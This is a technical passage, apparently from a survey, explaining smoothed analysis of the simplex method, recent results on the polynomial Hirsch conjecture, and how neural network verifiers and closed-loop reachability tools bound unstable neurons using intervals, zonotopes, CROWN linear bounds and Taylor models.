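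n⁸⁶ · d⁵⁵ · σ⁻³⁰.

This is polynomial but far too large to say anything about real running times. Bach and Huiberts reduced its main term to

σ^(−1/2) · d^(11/4) · (log n)^(7/4).

If the noise becomes 100 times smaller, the older bound grows by a factor of 10⁶⁰, and this one grows at most tenfold.

The version of simplex in these proofs uses the *shadow vertex rule*. It projects the feasible region onto a plane and follows the corners that lie on the outline of this projection, the shadow. The real objective and an auxiliary one define the plane. Bach and Huiberts choose the auxiliary objective at random, so the plane is unlikely to line up badly with the region.

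They also prove that the dependence on σ is essentially the best possible. On some programs, even after the noise is added, every simplex method needs a number of pivots that grows almost as fast as σ^(−1/2) as σ shrinks. These programs have about (4/σ)^d inequalities, so they are enormous even for moderate d.

### Does the noise describe anything real?

The computer scientist Heiko Röglin told Quanta Magazine that Bach and Huiberts had given "the first really convincing explanation for the method's practical efficiency". But in the same month, Bach, Black, Huiberts and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that the noise assumed in smoothed analysis does not match real linear programs.

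Usually less than 0.1% of the coefficients in a real linear program are nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to all of them. In Klee and Minty's cube, each inequality involves at most two variables. If the noise changes only the nonzero coefficients, even by a small constant amount, the simplex method with Bland's rule still takes the exponentially long path.

Small independent changes can also ruin a real model. In PILOT4, a standard test problem, randomly changing the coefficients of one constraint by 0.1% causes the original solution to violate that constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients evidently depend on each other, even though they look arbitrary. Smoothed analysis also predicts better performance with more noise, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

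Bach and colleagues therefore studied what simplex software actually does. It accepts solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, typically 10⁻⁶. It also shifts the limits of the constraints or the objective at random by a similar amount before it starts. The constraint coefficients stay as they are, so zeros remain zeros. For a simplex method with such shifts, they prove a bound on the expected number of pivots that, apart from logarithmic factors, grows like

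d^(3/2) · √(M/η),

where η is the size of the random shifts and M measures the width of the feasible region. In most problems from a standard benchmark collection, the region was narrower than a cube of side 1.

This explanation rests on observable properties of software and data, but the pivot count it gives is still far higher than measured counts. With 1,000 variables, M = 25 (about the value for such a cube) and η = 10⁻⁷, the expression gives 500 million pivots, while linear growth suggests thousands. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule.

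### The results of November 2026

Klee and Minty's cube does not rule out a fast simplex method, because a better pivot rule would take the direct edge. But no pivot rule can always be fast unless a short path always exists. In 1957, Warren Hirsch conjectured that at most n − d edges separate any two corners of a region with n faces in d dimensions. For an ordinary cube, with six faces in three dimensions, this bound is three edges, which is the distance between opposite corners.

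Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its distance exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. This left open the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which states that the distance is always at most some polynomial in n and d. Gil Kalai led an open online collaboration on this conjecture the same year, but it did not settle the question.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released the disproof on 24 November 2026, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed it. In some regions, the shortest path between two corners has more than polynomially many edges. The simplex method moves along edges, so no pivot rule can take it from one of these corners to the other in polynomially many steps.

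The obstacle is that each step must follow an edge. In February, Natura (2026) had proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that short paths always exist if steps may also cross the interior of the region. Each step follows a direction that an edge could have if the constraints had different limits. For m equality constraints on non-negative variables, about m² · log m steps are enough. But constructing the path this way requires already knowing the destination, so the proof does not give a new way to solve linear programs.

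On the same day as the disproof, OpenAI also released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming. Older polynomial-time methods, such as Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 ellipsoid method, are only *weakly polynomial*, because the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In 1998, Stephen Smale listed finding such an algorithm among the major problems for the next century.

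Neither result changes much for users of simplex software. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts cites an AI model's calculation that the smallest region in the disproof has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. More importantly, the software shifts the constraints, so it does not stay exactly on the original edges. Huiberts concludes that these shifts "provably" speed up the simplex method, because they allow polynomial running time where following the edges exactly does not.

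The complexity of network verification does not change either. The proof that verifying a single pass is in NP requires only that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, which Khachiyan had already shown.

### How much of this applies to neural networks

The results on simplex bound the time needed to solve each linear program, but a network verifier's main problem is that it may have to solve up to 2^U of them, where U is the number of unstable neurons. Solving each one a thousand times faster would compensate for only about ten more unstable neurons, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

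Simplex has a practical advantage when a verifier splits a neuron. The new linear program differs from the old one in only a few constraints, so simplex can continue from the previous solution and often needs only a few more pivots.

Of the explanations for why SAT solvers are usually fast, backdoors apply most directly to neural network verification. The unstable neurons are a backdoor, because fixing their phases leaves a linear program. Unlike a SAT solver, a network verifier can find this backdoor with little computation, by bounding each neuron's weighted sum. Community structure is a less promising explanation, since every neuron in a fully connected layer depends on all neurons in the layer before it.

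The case for clause learning is also weaker. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved more properties than NeuralSAT, which learns clauses. The tools differ in many other ways, so this does not show that clause learning is useless, but good bounds can evidently matter more.

### Why small input sets have few unstable neurons

Suppose the input set is a box that extends a distance r from its centre in every direction. A first-layer neuron with weights w₁, …, w_d has some weighted sum s at the centre. Within the box, the sum ranges from

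s − r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) to s + r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The neuron is unstable only if this range includes both positive and negative values. Take the sum 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and a box that extends r in each direction from (0.3, 0.4). The sum is 0.7 at the centre and can change by at most 3r within the box, because the weights' absolute values add up to 3. The neuron is therefore unstable only if r is greater than 0.7/3, or about 0.23. In a smaller box, the sum is always positive, so the neuron is always active.

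If the neurons' switching boundaries are spread fairly evenly, halving r roughly halves the number of unstable neurons in the first layer. Splitting the input set can therefore reduce the total number of patterns. A one-layer network with 40 unstable neurons has up to 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion. Halving both input ranges of a two-input box gives four smaller boxes. If each has 20 unstable neurons, the total is at most 4 · 2²⁰ patterns, or about 4 million. With many inputs, halving every input range creates so many boxes that the gain is lost.

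### Unstable neurons and solving time

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) measured this effect on classifiers of handwritten digits. The verifier checked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could change the network's answer. In one network with 4,804 ReLU neurons, it proved on average that 1,553 were always active and 3,130 always inactive. The remaining 121, or 2.5%, might have been unstable, and solving took 3.5 seconds on average.

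A second network with the same architecture but different training took about 100 times longer. Across the networks tested, solving time depended more on how many neurons the verifier could not prove stable than on the total number of neurons. It also depended on how many of the ten digits the verifier could rule out beforehand.

The typical work is far less than even the number of unstable neurons suggests. With 121 unstable neurons, there are up to 2.7 × 10³⁶ patterns, and no computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of them in 3.5 seconds. Most patterns are impossible or are ruled out in large groups when a relaxed linear program has no solution.

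*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) says that the main bottleneck for verification speed is the number of neurons on which the verifier has to branch, and describes how to train networks to have fewer of them.

These measurements concern small changes to single images, but a proof about a controller may have to cover a much larger set of inputs. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) found that solving time grew exponentially with the number of hidden layers and with the number of neurons in each, though the times remained manageable for the networks tested. The growth is likely due to the many neurons that switch between active and inactive across the region of states a stability proof covers.

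The count also depends on the quality of the bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that every ReLU neuron a tool proves stable halves the worst-case number of cases, and tighter bounds prove more neurons stable. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let a neuron in the second layer have the weighted sum

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5.

Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1. If a tool uses only these ranges, it bounds the neuron's input between −1.5 and 0.5, so the neuron seems unstable. But the two terms add up to |x|, which is at most 1, so the input never exceeds −0.5 and the neuron is always inactive. The triangle relaxation is enough to prove this, because its upper bounds on the terms, 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5, add up to 1. The tool then no longer has to split this neuron.

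## How can a set be pushed through a network without trying every case?

At every control step, a closed-loop tool has to analyse the network again and compute the set of all control inputs it may output, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Most tools therefore avoid splitting neurons into active and inactive cases. They enclose each neuron's output in a simple shape that covers both cases and pass this shape on to the next layer. The work per layer then grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but the tools give up completeness.

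According to Sasaki and colleagues, the tools in the 2026 closed-loop competition used different shapes. JuliaReach enclosed the network's outputs in zonotopes, CROWN-Reach used linear bounds, and immrax combined linear bounds with intervals. CORA used polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides.

All these methods handle a layer in two stages. They first enclose the *affine* part of the layer, which is the weighted sums s = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. They then enclose the result of the activation function.

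### Intervals

Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) give the formulas in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. If the inputs of a layer have the midpoints c and the half-widths r, its weighted sums have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which is [0, u] for an unstable neuron. Sigmoid and tanh always increase, so they turn [l, u] into [σ(l), σ(u)] in the same way. A layer with n inputs and n neurons needs about 2n² multiplications.

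Precision is lost when a later calculation combines two quantities that depend on each other. In the one-neuron system, the state x lies in [−1, 1] and the next state is x − 0.5·ReLU(x). Interval arithmetic puts ReLU(x) in [0, 1] and the control input in [−0.5, 0]. Adding this to the range of x gives

[−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0] = [−1.5, 1],

but the exact set is [−1, 0.5]. To reach −1.5, the system would have to start at −1 and brake as hard as possible, and this controller brakes only when x is positive. To reach 1, it would have to start at 1 and not brake at all.

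The same loss occurs inside a network, even without unstable neurons. Suppose one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next layer averages the two results, which gives x₁ again. (Large enough biases can keep all the neurons active.) If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the sum and the difference each lie in [−2, 2], and interval arithmetic puts their average in [−2, 2]. The two layers leave x₁ unchanged but double the width of its interval, so ten such pairs would multiply the width by 1,024.

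### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of these dependencies by writing every quantity as a formula in shared variables. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, which introduced the verifier DeepZ, Singh, Gehr and colleagues call them noise symbols. Each symbol ε₁, …, εₚ can take any value between −1 and 1, and the set consists of all points

x = c + Gε,

where c is the centre and the columns of the matrix G are the generators. The range of one coordinate is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G.

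An affine layer maps the centre c to exactly Wc + b and the generators G to exactly WG. In the example with two inputs, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Their sum is ε₁ + ε₂ and their difference is ε₁ − ε₂. The average of the sum and the difference is ε₁, so its range is still [−1, 1].

ReLU is exact for stable neurons. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], the graph of ReLU lies between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λs and the upper one is λ(s − l). DeepZ takes the middle line and adds a new symbol for the distance to the two outer ones:

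y = λs + μ + μ·ε_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Singh and colleagues prove that this slope gives the parallelogram with the smallest area.

In the one-neuron system, x = ε₁, l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The neuron's output is y = 0.5x + 0.25 ± 0.25, or

y = 0.5ε₁ + 0.25 + 0.25ε₂.

The next state is then

x − 0.5y = 0.75ε₁ − 0.125 − 0.125ε₂,

which ranges from −1 to 0.75. The lower end is exact. The upper end is 0.25 too high because at x = 1 the parallelogram allows any y between 0.5 and 1, whereas the true output is 1.

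This result depends on using the same ε₁ for the state and the control input. A tool that kept only the control input's range, which is [−0.5, 0.25] under this enclosure, would get [−1.5, 1.25] for the next state, which is worse than interval arithmetic. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) therefore give the symbols permanent identities in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* to preserve linear dependencies from controller to plant.

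The control range is worse because the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. At x = −1, it allows any y between −0.5 and 0. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that neither the parallelogram nor the interval box contains the other, although the parallelogram has the smaller area. In this example, the parallelogram's area is 1 and the box's is 2.

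For sigmoid and tanh, DeepZ uses the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u as λ. The middle line and the error term become

y = λs + ½(σ(u) + σ(l) − λ(u + l)) ± ½(σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l)).

For tanh on [−1, 1], this is about 0.42s ± 0.34. The enclosure gives the exact output range but is loose in the middle. At s = 0, where tanh is 0, it allows any value between −0.34 and 0.34. These functions are also curved everywhere, so every neuron adds a generator unless its input is a single point, whereas with ReLU only unstable neurons add one.

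With p generators, an affine layer of n neurons needs about n²p multiplications, and each activation takes time proportional to p. This is fast enough for large networks. DeepZ analysed a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons in an average of 133 seconds per image. For 97% of the images, it proved that changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could not change the classifier's answer.

### Removing generators

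The competition's cruise controller has 100 neurons, so each pass through it can add up to 100 generators. A tool that kept them all could have 5,000 after 50 control steps. *Zonotents* (2026) defines the *order* of a zonotope as its number of generators per dimension. This benchmark has six state variables, so 5,000 generators would give an order of more than 800.

Tools therefore replace many generators with a few that enclose them. Antoine Girard's method, which *RAZeR* (2026) describes, works as follows for a zonotope in d dimensions and a target order ρ:

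1. Keep (ρ − 1)d generators.
2. Add up the absolute values of the others, coordinate by coordinate. These sums are the half-widths of a box that contains everything the surplus generators can contribute.
3. Replace the surplus generators with the sides of this box, which are at most d new generators.

For example, the three surplus generators (0.3, 0.3), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2) have coordinate sums of 0.6 and 0.6, so (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) replace them. The range of each coordinate stays the same, but the difference between the two coordinates can now vary by ±1.2 instead of ±0.2. This sixfold widening matters if the next layer computes that difference or the unsafe set depends on it.

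Reduction also removes the link to earlier quantities. In the one-neuron system, a tool can merge 0.75ε₁ − 0.125ε₂ into 0.875ε₃ without changing the range of the next state. But ε₁ also represents the starting state, so after the merger the two states no longer share a symbol. The zonotope bounds on the change in state over one step then widen from [−0.5, 0.25] to [−2, 1.75].

Other methods try to fit the surplus more closely. *RAZeR* distinguishes boxing from absorption, which aligns the box with some of the kept generators and so only has to lengthen them. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) lists methods based on principal component analysis, clustering and singular value decomposition, and notes that their tightness is hard to characterise. The choice of method may matter less than the shape of the sets. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear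 systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) compared several methods from CORA with a new one on a pendulum that can hit a wall, and found that the error in volume depended mainly on that shape.

### Linear bounds

A zonotope has to use the same slope above and below the graph of ReLU. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, removes this restriction. For an unstable neuron with input s between l and u, it uses the bounds

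αs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the graph.

CROWN then works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound. To find an upper bound:

1. Write the quantity as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
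3. Substitute the affine formula for the weighted sums, which is exact. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate.

For a lower bound, the lines in step 2 change places.

In the one-neuron system, y has a negative coefficient in x − 0.5y. The upper bound therefore uses the lower line y ≥ x, and the lower bound uses the upper line y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. This gives

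0.75x − 0.25 ≤ next state ≤ 0.5x,

and so the range [−1, 0.5], which is exact. The bounds are also functions of x, so a tool can still see how the next state depends on the current one.

For tanh and sigmoid, the lines depend on the curvature. Where the function curves upwards (u ≤ 0), the straight line between its two end points is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. Where it curves downwards (l ≥ 0), the line between the end points is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. If the range includes both parts, CROWN's upper line passes through the left end point and touches the curve to the right of zero, while its lower line passes through the right end point and touches the curve to the left of zero. CROWN finds the points of contact by binary search.

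For tanh on [−1, 1], the two lines are about 0.82s ± 0.055. At s = 0 this enclosure is a sixth as wide as DeepZ's, but it allows outputs up to 0.87, although tanh(1) is 0.76. DeepZ's formula keeps the output range exact by accepting a wider enclosure in the middle.

Before CROWN can draw the lines for a neuron, it needs bounds on that neuron's input, so it repeats the backward calculation for every layer. For m layers of n neurons each, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations. With m = 5 and n = 20, that is 200,000 operations, which a computer finishes in well under a second. Intervals take on the order of mn² operations, or 2,000 for the same network. The number of operations for zonotopes without reduction also grows like m²n³ if most neurons are unstable.

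Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from choosing the lower line freely by comparing CROWN with an older method, Fast-Lin, whose lower line is parallel to the upper one, as in a zonotope. On two large image classifiers, CROWN certified perturbations 19% to 26% larger but took about twice as long. Singh and colleagues found DeepZ and Fast-Lin equally precise on a small digit classifier, so zonotopes probably have a similar disadvantage against CROWN.

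### Optimising the slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the step-by-step adjustment of α used in α,β-CROWN. It adjusts α by gradient descent, the same technique used to train networks. This method, α-CROWN, can be more precise than solving a linear program with the triangle relaxation, even though each triangle is at least as tight as CROWN's two lines.

The reason is that the linear program uses fixed bounds on each neuron's input. Suppose a second neuron receives the next state minus 0.6. If a tool starts with α = 0 for the first neuron, its upper bound on the next state is 1, so the second neuron's input seems to range from −1.6 to 0.4 and the neuron seems unstable. A linear program that draws the second neuron's triangle for this range gives an upper bound of 0.3 on its output. If the tool instead raises α to 1, the bound on the next state falls to 0.5.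 The second neuron's input is then at most −0.1, so the neuron is always inactive and outputs 0.

Xu and colleagues combined these bounds with splitting. On the deepest of their three image classifiers, their verifier took 82 seconds per query on average, compared with about 1,850 seconds for the best competitor that used linear programs. They still needed a linear program occasionally, because the phases chosen when splitting several neurons can contradict each other, and these linear bounds alone may not be enough to detect the contradiction.

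### What simple enclosures cannot do

A second small function shows where all these methods lose precision. The larger of two numbers is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the result. The table gives the range each method computes for this function and for the one-neuron system.

| Method | One-neuron system | Maximum of two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1.5, 1] | [0, 2] |
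| Zonotope | [−1, 0.75] | [0, 1.5] |
| CROWN | [−1, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] |
| Triangle relaxation | [−1, 0.5] | [0, 1.5] |
| Exact range | [−1, 0.5] | [0, 1] |

The triangle is the tightest convex shape around the graph of a single ReLU neuron. (A set is *convex* if it contains the line segment between any two of its points.) The triangle still gives 1.5, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the neuron's input is 0 and the triangle allows an output of 0.5.

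Computing the maximum with a different network does not avoid this. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any size that computes the maximum of two numbers has an exact triangle relaxation for every input box. They consider a region around a point where x₁ = x₂, small enough that every neuron either never switches there or switches exactly along the line x₁ = x₂. In this region, a network with one ReLU neuron computes the same function and has a relaxation at least as tight as the original network's. That one-neuron network is the formula above, whose relaxation is not exact.

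Functions of one variable are easier. For every convex piecewise-linear one, CROWN's lines or the triangle relaxation can exactly analyse some network that computes it. Intervals can do the same for every piecewise-linear function that only increases or only decreases, but not for a function as simple as |x|.

These results concern exactness. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as accurate as one likes. But there is no reason to expect an ordinary trained network to resemble the one in the proof. Developers can train networks so that intervals work well on them, but this makes the networks considerably less accurate.

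### Looking at several neurons together

A natural remedy is to enclose several neurons jointly, which works for the maximum. Since x₁ is at most 1, the neuron's output is at most 1 − x₂, so the maximum is at most 1. The triangle does not include the bound 1 − x₂ because it depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂, not on the two inputs separately.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint enclosures cannot always be exact, even if a tool computes the tightest convex enclosure of every layer.

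A small network shows how enclosing each layer's outputs in a convex set can introduce error. Suppose the input x lies in [−1, 1] and the first layer computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). At least one of them is always 0, so the possible pairs (a, b) form an L shape with its ends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest convex set containing the L is a triangle, which includes the point (0.5, 0.5). If the following layers compute the smaller of a and b, the true output is always 0, but any layer-by-layer convex enclosure also allows 0.5. Multiplying the output weight by 100 raises the error to 50, so no fixed limit on the error holds for all networks.

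Enclosing several layers together does not solve the problem either, unless a tool encloses all the layers at once. Mao and colleagues separate the two halves of such a network with layers that only copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, a method that can treat only a fixed fraction of the layers jointly cannot treat the two halves together. The result also covers sigmoid and tanh, and the proofs are formalised in Lean.

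Froese and colleagues showed that even roughly approximating a network's maximum is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The theorem of Mao and colleagues covers only convex relaxations, but it doesn't assume P ≠ NP and holds however long the tool computes.

### Wide input sets

Mao and colleagues proved that for any input set, however narrow, the method fails on some network. An engineer instead has one network and can choose the input sets, and the enclosures tighten as the set shrinks. If no neuron is unstable on the set, the network is affine there, and both zonotopes and CROWN are exact.

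DeepZ can lose precision quickly as the input set widens. In experiments on a digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, it proved 97% of the properties when every pixel could change by 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds because a wider set makes more neurons unstable, which adds generators.

Splitting a wide set and enclosing each part separately can tighten the enclosure. In the one-neuron system, cutting [−1, 1] at zero makes the zonotope exact, because the neuron is stable on both halves. The same cut makes the enclosure exact in the L-shaped example, because each half of the input produces only one arm of the L. More generally, Mao and colleagues prove that their layer-by-layer relaxation is exact if the parts are small enough for every layer to map each part to a convex set.

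Smooth activation functions never become exactly linear, but the error of a linear approximation shrinks quickly as the input interval narrows. For tanh, DeepZ's error term falls from 0.34 on [−1, 1] to 0.17 on each half and to less than 0.05 on each quarter.

The number of parts is again exponential in the worst case. With the triangle relaxation, a tool may have to keep splitting until no part contains an unstable neuron. Mao and colleagues show that their joint relaxation never requires more parts than this, and that on some networks it requires exponentially fewer than a common method equivalent to CROWN. But each part takes longer to analyse because the tool must compute a convex enclosure of a whole layer.

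## Why do errors grow over many control steps, and what does it cost to contain them?

Each control step starts from the set computed in the previous step, so an error that is harmless in a single pass through the network can grow over many steps until the computed set contains far more states than the system can reach.

### One control period

Most tools repeat the same loop, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe as set propagation:

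1. Take the set of states at the current sampling time and enclose all control inputs that the network may output for it.
2. Hold the control input constant and enclose every solution of the differential equation until the next sampling time.
3. Compare this enclosure with the unsafe set.
4. Evaluate it at the end of the period. The result is the set of states for the next round.

The enclosure in step 2 is a *flowpipe*. It covers all times between two samples, not only the sampling times. Tools often divide the sampling period into shorter time steps and compute one flowpipe segment for each.

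If the differential equation is linear, a fixed matrix maps each segment to the next, and the tool adds a set that accounts for disturbances. Nonlinear equations need another method, and many tools use Taylor models.

### Taylor models

A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval, called the *remainder*, that bounds the polynomial's error. In a flowpipe, the polynomial's variables are the initial state x₀ and the time t, so one formula describes the runs from all initial states.

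Take the equation dx/dt = −x, with x₀ between −1 and 1, over 0.2 time units. The state starts at x₀ and initially changes at the rate −x₀, which suggests the polynomial x₀ − x₀t. To bound its error, the tool rewrites the differential equation as an integral equation:

x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

It then guesses that the solution stays within some distance r of the polynomial. Substituting x₀ − x₀s ± r into the integral gives

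x₀ − x₀t + x₀t²/2 ± rt.

The last two terms are the new error. For t up to 0.2, they add up to at most 0.02 + 0.2r. The guess r = 0.02 fails because the new error could be 0.024. The guess r = 0.03 works because the new error is at most 0.026, which is within the guess. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution is within 0.03 of the Taylor polynomial. At t = 0.2, the Taylor model gives 0.8x₀ ± 0.03, and the exact solution is about 0.819x₀.

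If no guess works, the tool shortens the time step. It can also use a polynomial of higher degree. Adding the term x₀t²/2 to the polynomial reduces the remainder to less than 0.002.

The same check works for nonlinear equations. Multiplying polynomials raises their degree, so the tool moves all terms above a chosen degree into the remainder.

### A rotating box

Much of the error growth comes from fitting a simple shape around a set again and again, which researchers call the *wrapping effect*. An undamped spring shows it well:

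dx/dt = v, dv/dt = −x.

In the plane of position x and velocity v, every state circles the origin at the same angular speed, so a set of states rotates without changing its size or shape.

Suppose a tool stores sets as upright boxes and starts with the square in which x and v both lie between −1 and 1. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends from −1.41 to 1.41 in both directions. The tool continues with this larger box, so after another eighth of a turn its box extends from −2 to 2, although the true set is the original square again. After a full turn, the box is 16 times too wide.

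Shorter steps make this worse. With steps of 10 degrees, the box grows by 16% each time, so after the 36 steps of a full turn it is about 200 times too wide.

In the competition's TORA benchmark, a cart on such a spring carries a rotating weight. The controller acts once a second and must keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The cart's position and velocity each start within 0.05 of a known value. If we ignore the weight's small effect on the cart, enclosing the set in a box at each of the 20 control steps would increase this uncertainty from 0.05 to about 32.

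Zonotopes and polynomials can be rotated exactly, so they avoid most of this growth. But a Taylor model's remainder is a box, so it grows in the same way. Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, reduces this growth inside the network with *symbolic remainders*. It keeps each old remainder box unchanged, multiplies together the matrices that later layers apply to it, and computes a new box only at the end. For the spring, the product of eight eighth-turns is the identity matrix, so this method would return the original square. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers, rather than in proportion to it.

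The effect can ruin an analysis even when every other part is precise. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied an oscillator whose damping depends on a sigmoid function. The true reachable sets were never wider than 1 and eventually shrank to a point, but the computed sets exploded once the box that the method carried from step to step was about 1 wide.

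### Keeping the link between state and control

A second source of error growth is specific to control loops. The simplest closed-loop tools compute the range of the network's outputs and pass it to a tool for differential equations as if the control input were an independent disturbance.

In the one-neuron system, this mistake turns [−1, 1] into [−1.5, 1] in a single step. Each later step leaves the upper end at 1 and moves the lower end down by another 0.5. After ten steps the computed set is [−6, 1], while the exact set is about [−1, 0.001].

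To avoid this, a tool has to express the control input as a function of the state over the whole control period. The zonotope enclosure of the one-neuron network, for example, amounts to

u = −0.25x₀ − 0.125 ± 0.125.

Since the plant is dx/dt = u, the flowpipe for the first period is

x(t) = x₀ − (0.25x₀ + 0.125)t ± 0.125t.

This is a Taylor model in x₀ and t, and at t = 1 it gives the zonotope's range of [−1, 0.75].

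CROWN-Reach works on this principle. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it uses CROWN to compute linear bounds on the network and combines them symbolically with Taylor models of the plant, which come from an older tool, Flow*.

POLAR-Express and its predecessor POLAR use polynomials for the network too. They pass a Taylor model through the network layer by layer, so that the control input becomes a polynomial in the system's initial state, plus a remainder. For ReLU, POLAR-Express uses *Bernstein polynomials*, which it builds from the function's values at evenly spaced points. On the interval from −1 to 1, the polynomial of degree 2 is (s + 1)²/4. It lies above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is largest at zero, where it is 0.25. Shifting the polynomial down by half the gap gives

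ReLU(s) = (s + 1)²/4 − 0.125 ± 0.125.

The error is half that of the zonotope enclosure on the same interval, and the upper bound on the next state in the one-neuron system falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

For sigmoid and tanh, the tool tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that gives the smaller error after the two Taylor models are combined. The polynomial that is more accurate on its own can produce a larger combined error. In an example from Wang and colleagues, its combined remainder was almost twice as wide as the other polynomial's.

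Earlier tools such as ReachNN fitted a single polynomial to the whole network. This also preserves the link between the network's inputs and outputs, but it requires sampling the input space, which is practical only when the input has few dimensions.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the link matters on 30 verification problems. Their baseline joined α,β-CROWN to Flow* and passed only the control input's range between them. It proved none of the properties and disproved two, although α,β-CROWN is among the best tools for a single pass. POLAR-Express proved 26 and disproved the other four. The loose sets also slowed the baseline. On the cruise controller, it ran for half an hour without a result, while POLAR-Express finished in less than three seconds. Wang and colleagues were testing their own tool, but the choice of settings alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

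### JuliaReach's conversions

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it must convert between them at every control step. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) explains how it limits the precision lost in these conversions.

In their example, one coordinate of a Taylor model is

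0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7,

where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. A zonotope can represent the linear terms exactly but not the square. Since 0.6x₁² lies between 0 and 0.6, JuliaReach replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3:

2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3.

This ranges from 0.8 to 3.2, while the original ranges from about 1.2 to 3.2. The lower bound is too low because the zonotope allows x₁ to be 1 while its square is 0.

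The network analysis turns this zonotope into another one that contains the control inputs. JuliaReach reduces the new zonotope's generators to a few sloping ones and a box. This form converts back into a Taylor model exactly, with the sloping generators as linear terms and the box as the remainder.

JuliaReach keeps the state's old Taylor model instead of converting the state back, and attaches the new one for the control input. This preserves the dependencies among the state variables. But the control input's Taylor model has its own variables, so the link between state and control is lost at this point. Wang and colleagues therefore count JuliaReach among the tools that enclose only ranges.

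The method was still precise enough to make JuliaReach the first tool to solve every problem in the 2021 competition, though it had to divide the initial set for some of them. The unicycle, for instance, reaches its goal only at the last moment. Without dividing the initial set, the final set met the requirements for three of the four state variables but extended slightly too far in the fourth. Dividing the initial set into 24 boxes solved the problem in 93 seconds. The 2026 version needed 21 boxes and 7 seconds.

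### Splitting the initial set

Splitting a wide set tightens the enclosures in a closed loop too. In the one-neuron system, splitting at zero makes the enclosure exact for a single step, and it stays exact for any number of steps because neither half ever crosses zero. This works only if the tool tracks how the control depends on the state. Otherwise, even the half [0, 1] grows to [−0.5, 1] after one step.

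Most systems need more cuts, and in several dimensions. Cutting each of n dimensions into k parts gives kⁿ boxes, and the tool has to analyse the whole time horizon for each. Ten parts per dimension make 100 boxes in two dimensions and a million in six. The analyses are independent, so they can run in parallel, but 64 processor cores reduce the time by a factor of 64 at most.

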